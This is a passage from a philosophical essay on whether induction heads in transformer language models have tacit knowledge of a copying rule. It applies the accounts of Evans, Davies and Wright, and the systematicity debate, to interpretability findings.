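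The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem in 1970 against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who explained people's speech by grammatical rules that they know but can't state. Quine asked how anyone could pick out one set of rules from the many that describe the same behaviour, if the speaker represents none of them explicitly. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies the challenge to language models and follows Martin Davies in distinguishing three relations a system can have to a rule. The system conforms to the rule if its behaviour matches the rule. It represents the rule explicitly if it stores a statement of it and retrieves that statement when needed, as a question-answering program might do with "Paris is the capital of France" in a database. It has tacit knowledge of the rule, the intermediate case, if it stores no statement but has an internal structure that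 corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour.

A network can easily conform to a rule. In one of Budding's examples, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs conforms both to a rule about pointy and floppy ears and to a rule about slitted and round pupils. Testing it on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show only which rule describes its behavior. The copying rules can't be told apart even by this kind of test.

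### Ten names and ten predicates

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed an answer in 1981. He was writing about theories of meaning, which are sets of axioms from which one can derive the meaning of every sentence in a language. Wright's *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986) explains and criticises the proposal. Evans imagined a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so the language has 100 sentences. If "a" refers to John and "F" means bald, then "Fa" means that John is bald.

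One theory of this language has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has 21 axioms, of which ten each give the reference of a name, ten each give the condition for a predicate to apply, and one states that a sentence is true if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to. Both theories produce the same 100 meanings, so a speaker who understands every sentence conforms to both.

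Evans separated the theories by their causal claims. On his account, someone tacitly knows that "a" refers to John if they have a disposition to judge any sentence that joins "a" to a predicate they understand as true if and only if John has the property. By a disposition Evans meant an underlying state that causes the judgments. A speaker who fits the list has 100 such states, each of which causes the response to one sentence. A speaker who fits the other theory has 20. Two of them together cause the response to any given sentence, and each contributes to the responses to ten sentences.

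These speakers should differ in how they learn and forget. A speaker with shared states could learn every word from ten sentences and then understand the other 90 without having heard them. If an injury then destroyed the state for "a", the speaker would lose all ten sentences containing it. A speaker with separate states would have to learn all 100 sentences and could lose "Fa" alone. Evans thought that a good neurophysiological account would settle which kind of speaker someone is. Wright objects that the evidence about learning and loss would determine which neurophysiological account to accept.

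Evans distinguished tacit knowledge of the axioms from belief in them. He compared a person who believes that a food is poisonous with a rat that avoids a food after it has made the rat sick. The person can use the belief in many ways, such as warning their family or taking small doses to build up resistance, while the rat just avoids the food. A speaker's grasp of an axiom resembles the rat's state, since it serves only to interpret sentences that contain the word the axiom is about. Philosophers therefore dispute whether "knowledge" is the right term, as Budding acknowledges. Whether an induction circuit has tacit knowledge in this sense depends on its causal structure, and having it would not mean that the model has any beliefs about copying.

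### The mirror constraint and Wright's objections

In a 1987 paper, Davies generalized Evans's answer into the mirror constraint, which requires a theory's derivations to match the causal structure of the system the theory describes. If the theory derives two results from a shared axiom, a shared state of the system should help to cause both.

This constraint distinguishes the two copying rules. In the previous-token circuit, overwriting the record of A at B's position should stop the model from finding B. In the pointer circuit, changing the fetched position of the earlier A from 2 to 7 should make the model copy the token at position 8. Neither change should have much effect on the other kind of circuit.

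Wright doubted that causal facts could favour the theory with 21 axioms. Even if a speaker has 20 shared states, one could describe the speaker with the list of 100 meanings plus the claim that, for instance, a single neural state helps to cause the understanding of every sentence containing "a". That claim isn't about meaning, so the causal facts give no reason to prefer a theory whose axioms are about meaning.

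He also noticed that Evans counted only 20 states for a theory with 21 axioms. Evans had defined each disposition by its effect on whole sentences, so someone who has the dispositions for names and predicates knows how to combine them. So no state of the speaker corresponds to the axiom about combination, although the theory couldn't yield the meaning of any sentence without it.

The definitions are also circular, because one can't understand what it is to know a name tacitly without already understanding what it is to know a predicate tacitly, and vice versa. Wright accepted that the ordinary idea of understanding a word is circular in the same way. But he expected an account of a disposition to specify what the disposition produces and under what conditions, without assuming other dispositions of the same kind.

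Wright's own proposal begins with homing pigeons. Without studying any birds, someone could work out a program that takes in what a pigeon can sense in an unfamiliar place and gives the direction home. Whether real pigeons embody that program is then an empirical question. Wright suggests treating theories of meaning the same way. The set of axioms has to be finite, but the axioms need not correspond one-to-one to physical states. He admits that someone still has to explain what it means for a system to embody a program.

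*Tacit Knowledge* (1997), which sets out Davies's replies to these criticisms, argues that Wright's alternative presupposes the mirror constraint. This seems right, because many different programs would send a pigeon in the same direction, and it is hard to see how to decide which one the pigeon embodies except by comparing the steps of each with the causes of its flight. The work on induction heads has two similar stages. One can check on paper that the toy circuit completes repeated pairs, and causal scrubbing then tests whether a trained model works that way.

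### Three conditions for a network

In 1990 Davies proposed three conditions for a neural network to have tacit knowledge. Budding illustrates them with a small network that reads prompts about tourist attractions and answers "Paris" or "Berlin".

- **Semantic description.** The network's inputs and outputs must register or represent something. Here the prompts are about attractions and the answers name cities.
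- **Causal systematicity.** When several input–output transitions fit a common pattern, one internal mechanism must mediate them all. Davies calls it a causal common factor. If the network has one such factor for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, it meets the condition for that pattern. If it has memorised each prompt separately, it doesn't.
- **Syntactic structure.** The inputs that fit the pattern must share some property that leads the network to process them in the same way, such as a unit that is active for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower. "Syntactic" refers here to the physical form of the input and has nothing to do with grammar.

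Davies thought networks with distributed representations fail the condition of syntactic structure. Such a network represents a word by a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern shifts with the context. "Coffee" in "drinking coffee" may have a slightly different pattern from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee share no exact property, nothing guarantees that they engage the same mechanism, so the network also lacks causal systematicity.

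In *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, Schröder (1998) argues that the verdict has the awkward consequence of grouping distributed networks with look-up tables, though they seem quite different. He proposes a modified version of causal systematicity to distinguish them.

Budding relaxes the condition of syntactic structure instead. She requires only that inputs with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together, so that the network can recognise them and treat them alike. As evidence that this is enough, she cites experiments on factual recall in GPT-J, an early language model. The experimenters corrupted the model's activations until it gave wrong answers, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. This pointed to multilayer perceptrons in the middle layers. They then edited the weights there so that the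 model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The model also gave the new answer when they rephrased the prompt, and most unrelated facts stayed as they were. A network that had memorised each sentence separately should have changed its answer only for the edited sentence.

Budding considers this preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge. But the edits sometimes failed to carry over to paraphrases and sometimes disturbed other facts. A later study also found that edits at other places in the network worked about as well. If an edit succeeds almost anywhere, its success is poor evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

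### Completing a repeated pair

Neither Davies nor Budding discusses copying, so applying the conditions to induction circuits goes beyond what they wrote. The condition of semantic description is easy to satisfy, because the inputs register which tokens occur and in what order, and the output ranks the tokens that might come next. This holds even for random tokens that may mean nothing in English, since the circuit only has to register that they occurred.

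Causal systematicity is relative to a pattern. Here the pattern is that A B … A is followed by B, for any tokens A and B. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it covers 2.5 billion transitions from A to B. The table shows how many of them should fail when an experimenter damages different parts of the model.

| What the experimenter damages | Completions that should fail |
|---|---|
| One entry in a stored table of pairs | 1 |
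| One token's input vector, in a model with one previous-token head and one induction head | Up to 99,999, all those with the token as A or B |
| Either of the two heads | All 2.5 billion |

The rows correspond to losing one sentence, one word, and the ability to combine words in Evans's language. Evans's account could not cover the last of these losses, because it assigned no state to the axiom that joins names to predicates. In the subtitle of his 1987 paper, Davies asks whether a five per cent difference can matter, the difference being this one axiom added to 20 others. In copying, the ability to combine matters more than all the other items, because the token vectors alone cannot complete a pattern. The heads that combine them are separate parts that an experimenter can study or remove.

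The circularity is also less of a problem because an experimenter can test the circuit's parts separately. Whether the head attends to the right position shows how well a token works as A, even if the head then fails to copy B. The experimenter can also force the attention onto B and see how well the head copies it.

The objection about lists also has a reply. All 2.5 billion completions follow from a description of how the two heads work, which is by matching one token and copying its successor. One could list the completions and add that the same two heads cause them, but the list becomes unnecessary once that description is included.

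Removing a component is a weak test, however, because destroying the unembedding would also stop every completion, and the unembedding is not a copying rule. A better test changes the operation and checks that the change affects every filler. For example, the previous-token head could be made to attend two places back instead of one. In the toy text D A B C A, the head would then record A at C's position, so the final A would match there and the circuit would predict C. The same should hold for any tokens, so a single change would turn "copy what came next" into "copy what came after that". No single change to a table of independent entries could do this.

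Real previous-token heads also do other things, so damaging one would affect more than copying. Budding expects a causal common factor to take part only in transitions of its own type. That condition suits a stored fact but is too strict for the parts of a rule, since Evans's state for "a" takes part in sentences about ten different properties.

### More than a dozen heads

The comparison with a single pair of heads fits small models better than large ones. Ordinary models can develop more than a dozen induction heads, and in the experiment by Saanum and colleagues, matching still worked without a previous-token head. If no single head is necessary, the causal common factor is less obvious.

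Whether the model has tacit knowledge of one general copying rule or several narrow ones depends on which tokens each head copies. Suppose one head copied names, another punctuation and a third numbers. Each would be a common factor for its own group of tokens, and the model would have several narrow rules. If instead every head copies every token and their outputs add up, the heads are redundant instances of one mechanism. Disabling the heads one at a time should show which is the case, because losing a specialized head would weaken copying for its own group of tokens, while losing a redundant one would weaken copying slightly across the vocabulary.

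Existing results favour the view that induction heads are spare copies of one another, though no study has run exactly this experiment. Song and colleagues found that swapping matching weights between induction heads reduced accuracy only slightly. Results from Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that rare and common tokens share a copying mechanism, though they did not test individual tokens.

Interchangeability is a reasonable criterion for treating a dozen heads as one mechanism. One head can replace another for any tokens, but a table's entry for "cat sat" can't replace its entry for "dog ran". Without such a criterion, someone could object that the condition is too easy to meet, since a whole table of pairs could also be treated as one mechanism. Wright made a related complaint about Evans, who never explained when two neural states count as the same.

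By this criterion, the pointer heads in GPT-2 are a different mechanism from the previous-token circuit, because their matching weights compare positions. GPT-2 seems to have heads of both kinds. Under the mirror constraint, it would then tacitly know both copying rules, much as a person can know two methods of long multiplication that always give the same answer.

### What the matching inputs share

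The condition of syntactic structure is harder to apply to copying than to facts. All prompts about the Eiffel Tower mention the same thing, so they can share a pattern of activity that stands for it. But the texts "cat sat … cat" and "pen hat … pen" have no token in common.

The match relies on the same small subspace whichever tokens are involved, which shows that the heads treat different tokens in the same way. This shared format is one candidate for a property that matching inputs have in common, but it isn't unique to them, because a text with no repeated token also has its previous-token records in that subspace.

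A better candidate is a relation, the alignment between the query at the last position and the key at some earlier one. This alignment occurs in every text that fits the pattern and in no other. The attention score measures it and determines what the head copies. The alignment is a physical property with causal consequences, as Davies requires, although it belongs to a pair of vectors inside the network and not to the input layer, where he looked for it.

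Schröder would probably be unimpressed, since he considers Davies's notion of a syntactic property too weak to support the conclusion that systematic thought needs a language of thought. Any network that sorts inputs into two groups has some internal quantity that differs between them, so the condition is meaningful here only if the network computes that quantity in the same way for every token. The toy head does this exactly, and trained heads do it approximately.

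Davies's worry about coffee is also less of a problem for copying than for factual recall. A transformer's embedding table gives "coffee" the same vector in every sentence, so Budding's description of embeddings as containing information about context is true only of the later vectors. In a model with two attention layers, the induction heads read vectors close to the fixed ones in the table. In deeper models, earlier layers have changed the vectors by the time the induction heads read them, so the vectors for two occurrences of "coffee" are only similar, and something like Budding's weaker condition is necessary.

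Her version doesn't quite suit literal copying, however. For facts, it helps if related words have nearby vectors, because a question about the Eiffel Tower should get the same answer however someone phrases it. An induction head that copies literally needs nearly the same vector for two occurrences of a token and clearly different vectors for different tokens, even related ones, or "cat" will match "dog". Closeness in meaning is the right standard for heads that match similar tokens, as in translation.

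### Whether uneven copying breaks the mirroring

If a rule treats all tokens alike, every derivation from it has the same steps. But real copying is much stronger for some tokens than for others, and it fails for some undertrained ones. The mechanism might therefore seem not to match the rule.

The mirror constraint concerns which states cause which results, so it allows a shared state to cause some results more reliably than others. Under Evans's test, the pattern of failures can help show whether the state is shared. If it is, a token with a poor vector should be copied weakly in every pair that includes it, whereas if the model stored pairs separately, the token could fail with one partner and work with another.

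Measuring a few pairs together would separate these possibilities. Let S(A, B) be the induction strength, the change in the log-odds of B that comes from the order of the tokens. Take two tokens A and A′ in the first role, and B and B′ in the second, and calculate

$$I = S(A,B) - S(A,B') - S(A',B) + S(A',B')$$

If the four strengths are 6, 4, 5 and 3, in the order of the formula, then I is 0. The strengths differ only because A copies better than A′ and B better than B′. If the last strength is 7 instead of 3, I is 4, so copying strength depends partly on the particular pair. Small values of I across many pairs would mean that the variation comes from the individual tokens. The informal experiment on the two-layer model can't be used to calculate I, because it averaged each token's strength over random partners.

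The previous-token head's exceptions for particular words and punctuation marks are a more serious threat to the claim that the circuit mirrors the rule. The rule treats all tokens alike, but the mechanism takes different steps for these.

Causal scrubbing comes close to testing the mirror constraint directly, because it checks whether each step depends only on what the explanation allows. The simple copying rule recovered only about a third of the induction heads' contribution, while the fullest account, which included a list of exceptions, recovered most of it. The exceptions account for only a small part of that difference. The heads do not tacitly know the simple rule if the constraint has to hold exactly, but if it can hold by degrees, they know something more complicated, and the simple rule is a fair summary of it.

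### Tacit or explicit

In Davies's sense, a system represents a rule explicitly only if it stores a statement of the rule and uses that statement. No part of an induction circuit stores a statement about copying, so the circuit has at most tacit knowledge of a copying rule.

Budding also considers two other ways to separate tacit from explicit knowledge. One counts knowledge as tacit if an observer has to do a lot of interpretive work to find the rule. This fits the induction circuit, which researchers found only by examining a model's internals. The other counts knowledge as tacit only if nobody could describe the relevant structure even in principle. By that standard, the induction circuit's rule is explicit because researchers have described it. The second standard seems poorly suited to copying because it ignores whether the system consults the rule or has it built into its weights.

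The ABA/ABB circuit comes closer than an induction circuit to consulting a rule, because its later heads read a vector that determines which token they fetch. An induction circuit has no such vector for its copying rule, so an experimenter has to alter its heads to make it follow a different rule.

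## The dispute over calling it a genuine rule

Someone can accept that an induction circuit has tacit knowledge of copying, in Davies's sense, and still deny that it follows a genuine rule. One view is that it does follow a rule, because a single mechanism works for any token. Another is that one pattern built into the weights is too narrow to count as a rule. A third is that the circuit only approximates the rule, so whether it follows one is a matter of degree. Each view combines a claim about how copying works with a claim about what a rule is, and either could be wrong.

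### The argument that it is a rule

The positive argument has four premises.

1. A rule over variables is an operation on roles that applies in the same way to every filler.
2. The induction circuit operates on two roles, "the present token" and "the token before this one".
3. It operates in the same way whatever tokens fill those roles.
4. One mechanism does the work, so the circuit isn't a table of stored pairs.

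Millière and Buckner defend a similar view. They point out that the previous-token head always writes to the same subspace and a later head reads from it, so the subspace works "rather like a variable in a classical symbolic program". They also classify the circuit as what the philosopher Nicholas Shea calls non-content-specific computation, which applies the same procedure whatever the contents are.

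That phrase can mean that the steps are the same for every token, or that renaming the tokens makes no difference to the result. The first is true of every attention head, since they all take dot products, apply a softmax and add up values, including the head that completes "keep … in mind" from a learned table. The second is much more demanding, and the conclusion needs it. But Millière and Buckner's own description fits only the first. They write that an induction head attends to whichever earlier token is most similar to the present one, so that after "the cat sat on the mat. The dog" it can predict "sat". This presumably works because "dog" resembles "cat", and it should work less well if "invoice" replaces "dog".

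Premise 2 also involves some interpretation. Millière and Buckner list three conditions that philosophers usually set for saying that a pattern of activity represents something: it must carry the information, affect behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be able to misrepresent. The previous-token record meets the first two. Whether it meets the third is unclear in cases like "I've", where the head skips the apostrophe and records "I". Either the head has recorded the previous token wrongly, or its role is something like "the last word before this one" and the record is correct. This case fits both descriptions, but experiments over many texts can show which one predicts the head's behaviour better.

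Premise 4 is better supported, since induction heads can largely exchange their matching weights. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which is approximately true.

### The objection that one pattern is too narrow

A critic can accept all of that and still object that a person who knows a rule can also state it, negate it, combine it with other rules and apply it to a new role. The induction circuit carries out one operation, which it can't modify. If following a rule requires these abilities, the circuit doesn't follow one.

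The objection is partly wrong about combination, because copying does combine with other operations, though only in arrangements that training has produced. Griffiths and colleagues cite the circuit that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", in which induction heads work with heads that detect duplicates and heads that suppress a name. Small changes in syntax break this circuit, but its components also appear in circuits for other tasks. The objection is right about new roles. The circuit for ABA and ABB patterns can select a role from the prompt, but *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that it uses mostly different heads, so it doesn't extend what the induction circuit can do.

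The larger problem is that the classical account doesn't include the claim that a rule requires these abilities. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, a machine that takes P&Q and yields P can't state or negate this operation, which is built into it. They say directly that classicists and connectionists are not divided over explicit rules. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), which holds that neural networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality, repeats the point.

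Fodor and Pylyshyn do require structured representations, whose parts can have parts of their own. Their machine derives P from "P and Q", however complicated P is, so given "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)" it writes "A or B or C". An induction circuit has nothing like this, because each of its fillers is a single token.

This requirement applies to a whole system of representation. Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about minds, whose abilities come in related groups. They thought it absurd that a mind could draw the inference from premises with one, three or five parts joined by "and" but not from those with two, four or six. The induction circuit's narrowness is therefore a good reason to deny that it amounts to a language of thought, but a poor reason to deny that it follows a rule, unless "rule" means something stricter than it did for the people who made rules central to the dispute.

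### A complete list and an explanation of why it is complete

Recent defenders of the classical view have mostly argued from what networks do. The argument in Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, applies to induction heads, although the paper doesn't discuss them. It imagines a language with just four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network could store the four as a list and make no mistakes. But if every speaker turned out to have all four, an analysis into two names and a relation would explain why, and the list wouldn't, since a list of three sentences is just as possible.

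They also tested a network by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who claimed in 2023 to have met the challenge. It is a transformer trained on many small artificial languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations, such as repeating the preceding disc three times. The network reads some examples and then has to interpret a new phrase.

Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 phrases in the kind of language that Lake and Baroni had used for evaluation, and ran each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one difficult phrase, its accuracy was 62% when the word it had to generalise to meant green and 16% when it meant yellow. Because the colours are arbitrary labels, this difference means the network fails the renaming test.

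The network had trained only on operations whose results were two to eight discs long. It couldn't learn a word that meant "repeat nine times" or one that meant "repeat once". Repeating once is the identity function, Marcus's simplest example of a rule. When the examples included such words, the network failed even if the phrase it had to interpret was itself one of the examples, so that it only had to copy the answer. An induction circuit should be able to do that. The network is small and its training was narrow, so this is weak evidence about copying in language models, but it shows that a transformer can learn an impressive range of operations without learning to copy in general.

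Nobody tested people on the new phrases, as Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge, though they strongly doubt that people would fail in the same way.

Unlike the list of four sentences, an induction circuit explains why a model that completes "cat sat … cat" also completes "sat cat … sat". The same two heads produce both completions. A classicist can still ask why models have the circuit at all. Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted that anyone who says all minds are systematic must describe a mechanism that makes them so. The transformer architecture allows copying but does not require it, and the experiment by Şahin and colleagues showed that the mechanism is training that rewards copying.

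It is unclear whether a symbolic architecture does any better. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the philosopher Ken Aizawa's argument that the classical theory has the same problem, since a system can build representations from parts without being systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that one can contrive such a system, for example with a grammar that allows a only in the first place of a relation and b and c only in later places. They reply that this system needs a longer definition than a systematic one, so a symbolic system is systematic by default.

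A symbolic rule is shortest when it treats all tokens alike, and each exception makes it longer. An attention head's weights take up the same space however irregular they are, and a head with 64 dimensions can't treat 50,000 tokens exactly alike. If systematicity has to be guaranteed by the architecture, induction heads don't have it, but they come close because training rewards it.

### Rules by degrees

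Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, accepts that induction heads bind variables but calls the binding "fuzzy". He argues that a network's subspaces don't always work like separate memory slots, so roles can be more or less independent of fillers. In his view, operations in neural networks also depend on content to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary between those that do and those that don't.

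The evidence about copying supports this description, but degree can be measured in more than one way. One has to decide which measure matters before asking how closely a head follows a rule. Suppose that, in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one head raises the logit of the right token by an amount that varies evenly from 4 to 8, and that 4 is always enough to put it first. Another head raises it by exactly 6 for 99% of tokens and by nothing for the rest. Measured by average distance from a uniform 6, the second head is much closer to the rule (0.06 against 1.0). But it fails to copy 500 tokens, while the first head copies them all.

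One might also reply that every physical system only approximates the rule it follows. Voltages in a computer chip vary too, but any voltage above a threshold counts as a 1, so the variation disappears at each step. The softmax in an induction head has a similar effect when matches are strong, almost removing the differences between tokens from the attention. In the toy text of five tokens, match scores of 4 and 6 give attention of 93% and 99%, while scores of 10 and 12 both give more than 99.9%. The copying half of the head has no such step, so differences in how strongly it promotes each B pass into the output, which can be clearly graded even when the attention is nearly discrete.

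The graded view also assumes that the head approximates the copying rule. That may be wrong when exceptions to the rule help to predict English, since a head that made those exceptions more consistently would follow the rule less closely but predict text better.

### Implementation, elimination and approximation

These views correspond roughly to older positions about networks and symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionists face a dilemma. If networks have no structured representations, they can't explain thought, and if they do have them, they are implementing a Classical system and the symbolic theory was right. Millière notes that defenders of the language of thought have revived this argument for deep learning. They claim that if networks now match people on many tasks, the networks must be implementing the core of such a language.

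For induction heads, the argument would be that the circuit carries out a symbolic rule, that psychology and similar sciences care only about the rule, and that the circuit is therefore just hardware. Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that structured representation couldn't be the main point of disagreement, because connectionists had already tried many times to build it into networks. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) argues that "implementation" has a strict meaning and a looser everyday one, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn use the difference to hide the possibility that an implementation is informative.

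Even if the circuit only implements the rule "A B … A, so B", a theorist shouldn't ignore it, because it explains things the rule doesn't. Someone who knew only the rule would expect every token to copy equally well and would have no reason to expect the trouble that the circuit explains with undertrained tokens and long texts. The circuit also distinguishes the previous-token version from the pointer version, which carry out the same rule but should fail under different kinds of damage.

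Millière raises a further difficulty for the dilemma. If any network with real constituents counts as implementing a language of thought, the hypothesis rules out very little. If the hypothesis requires something more specific, such as discrete slots, current networks may not implement a language of thought.

The opposite view is that talk of rules is dispensable, because the weights already predict everything an induction circuit does, including the exceptions to the rule. McCoy and colleagues call this view eliminativism and quote its description of symbolic theories as "occasionally useful but often misleading". Fodor and Pylyshyn use the term differently, for the view that representations should be removed from psychology altogether.

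In GPT-2 small, one previous-token head and one induction head together have 393,216 weights. Nobody could predict from inspecting these weights that shifting the first head's attention by one place would make the model copy the token after next. The description in terms of roles does predict this, for any tokens. An eliminativist may accept that this is one of the cases where the rule is useful. The dispute is then over how often the rule is misleading, and the causal scrubbing results suggest that a theorist who relied only on its simplest version would often be misled.

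McCoy and colleagues reject both positions in favour of what Smolensky called limitivism, the view that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice. One reason they give is that their edits to the bindings in GPT-OSS usually worked but sometimes failed. They take this to mean that the model relies on something like symbols but doesn't treat them exactly as a symbol system would. This inference isn't secure, because edits would also sometimes fail if the model had exact symbols and the experimenters had described its roles slightly wrongly. Their finding that the idealised vectors were easier to decode than the model's own is better evidence.

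McCoy and colleagues leave open which limit is relevant and suggest several, including more training, larger networks and sharper versions of operations like the softmax. In principle, two of these work for copying. As the match score grows, the toy head's attention approaches 1, and as a head gets wider, accidental similarities between random token vectors shrink. More training is less certain to work. It should improve the vectors of rare tokens, but there is no reason to expect it to remove exceptions that help to predict English. McCoy and colleagues think that departures from symbol structure may give networks abilities that purely symbolic systems lack, and if so, training might preserve the departures.

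Griffiths and colleagues, who call the copying of induction heads "largely content-independent", also expect the truth to lie between implementation and elimination. They mainly ask what symbols are still needed for, using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: computational (the problem a system solves and the ideal solution), algorithmic (the representations and steps it uses) and implementation (their physical form). They argue that symbols remain valuable at the computational level, partly because networks show these abilities only after training on data that symbolic systems produced, such as language and computer code. They think the traditional evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level has weakened, because networks now produce the behaviour that was thought to require symbols.

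In the case of copying, the ideal induction rule belongs to the computational level, and the previous-token and pointer circuits are two algorithms for it. Griffiths and colleagues consider the behavioural evidence weakened and ask for evidence about how networks produce such behaviour. The evidence about these circuits is of that kind, since it comes from weights and interventions. It supports, at least roughly, an algorithm with roles and fillers. Fodor and Pylyshyn would care most about the algorithmic level, because they held that the physical counterparts of symbols must cause what the system does. A symbolic description of the problem alone wouldn't satisfy them.

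### Facts about copying and uses of "rule"

If two people agreed on every possible measurement of an induction circuit but still disagreed about whether it implements a genuine rule, they would be disagreeing about what "rule" means or what counts as an explanation.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does copying work equally well for every token? | Fact | Measuring copying strength across the whole vocabulary |
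| Do the exceptions depend on particular words? | Fact | Swapping words in ordinary prose and recording where the heads attend |
| Can copying take part in other operations? | Fact | Tracing which later heads use the induction heads' output |
| Does a rule have to hold exactly? | Word | A choice of definition |
| Must a rule-follower be able to state or negate the rule? | Word | A choice of definition |
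| Must a rule accept fillers that have parts? | Word | A choice of definition |
| Does the model have such fillers elsewhere? | Fact | Looking for nested bindings |
| Does the circuit explain systematic copying? | Partly each | Training many models on varied text, and agreeing on what an explanation must guarantee |

Some definitions of "rule" are still better than others. If following a rule requires perfect performance, people don't follow rules either. Millière points out that both people and language models reason more accurately when the content is familiar and plausible. Goodale and Mascarenhas repeat the standard classicist answer that a faculty can be systematic even if the circumstances of its use sometimes interfere. For example, someone might misread a sentence because of a bad experience with a person named in it.

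A defender of induction heads could give the same answer about undertrained tokens, whose poor vectors may interfere with a general ability to copy. The answer won't work for the previous-token head's treatment of "an" or the apostrophe. The vectors of such common tokens are well trained, so those exceptions are part of what the head has learned.
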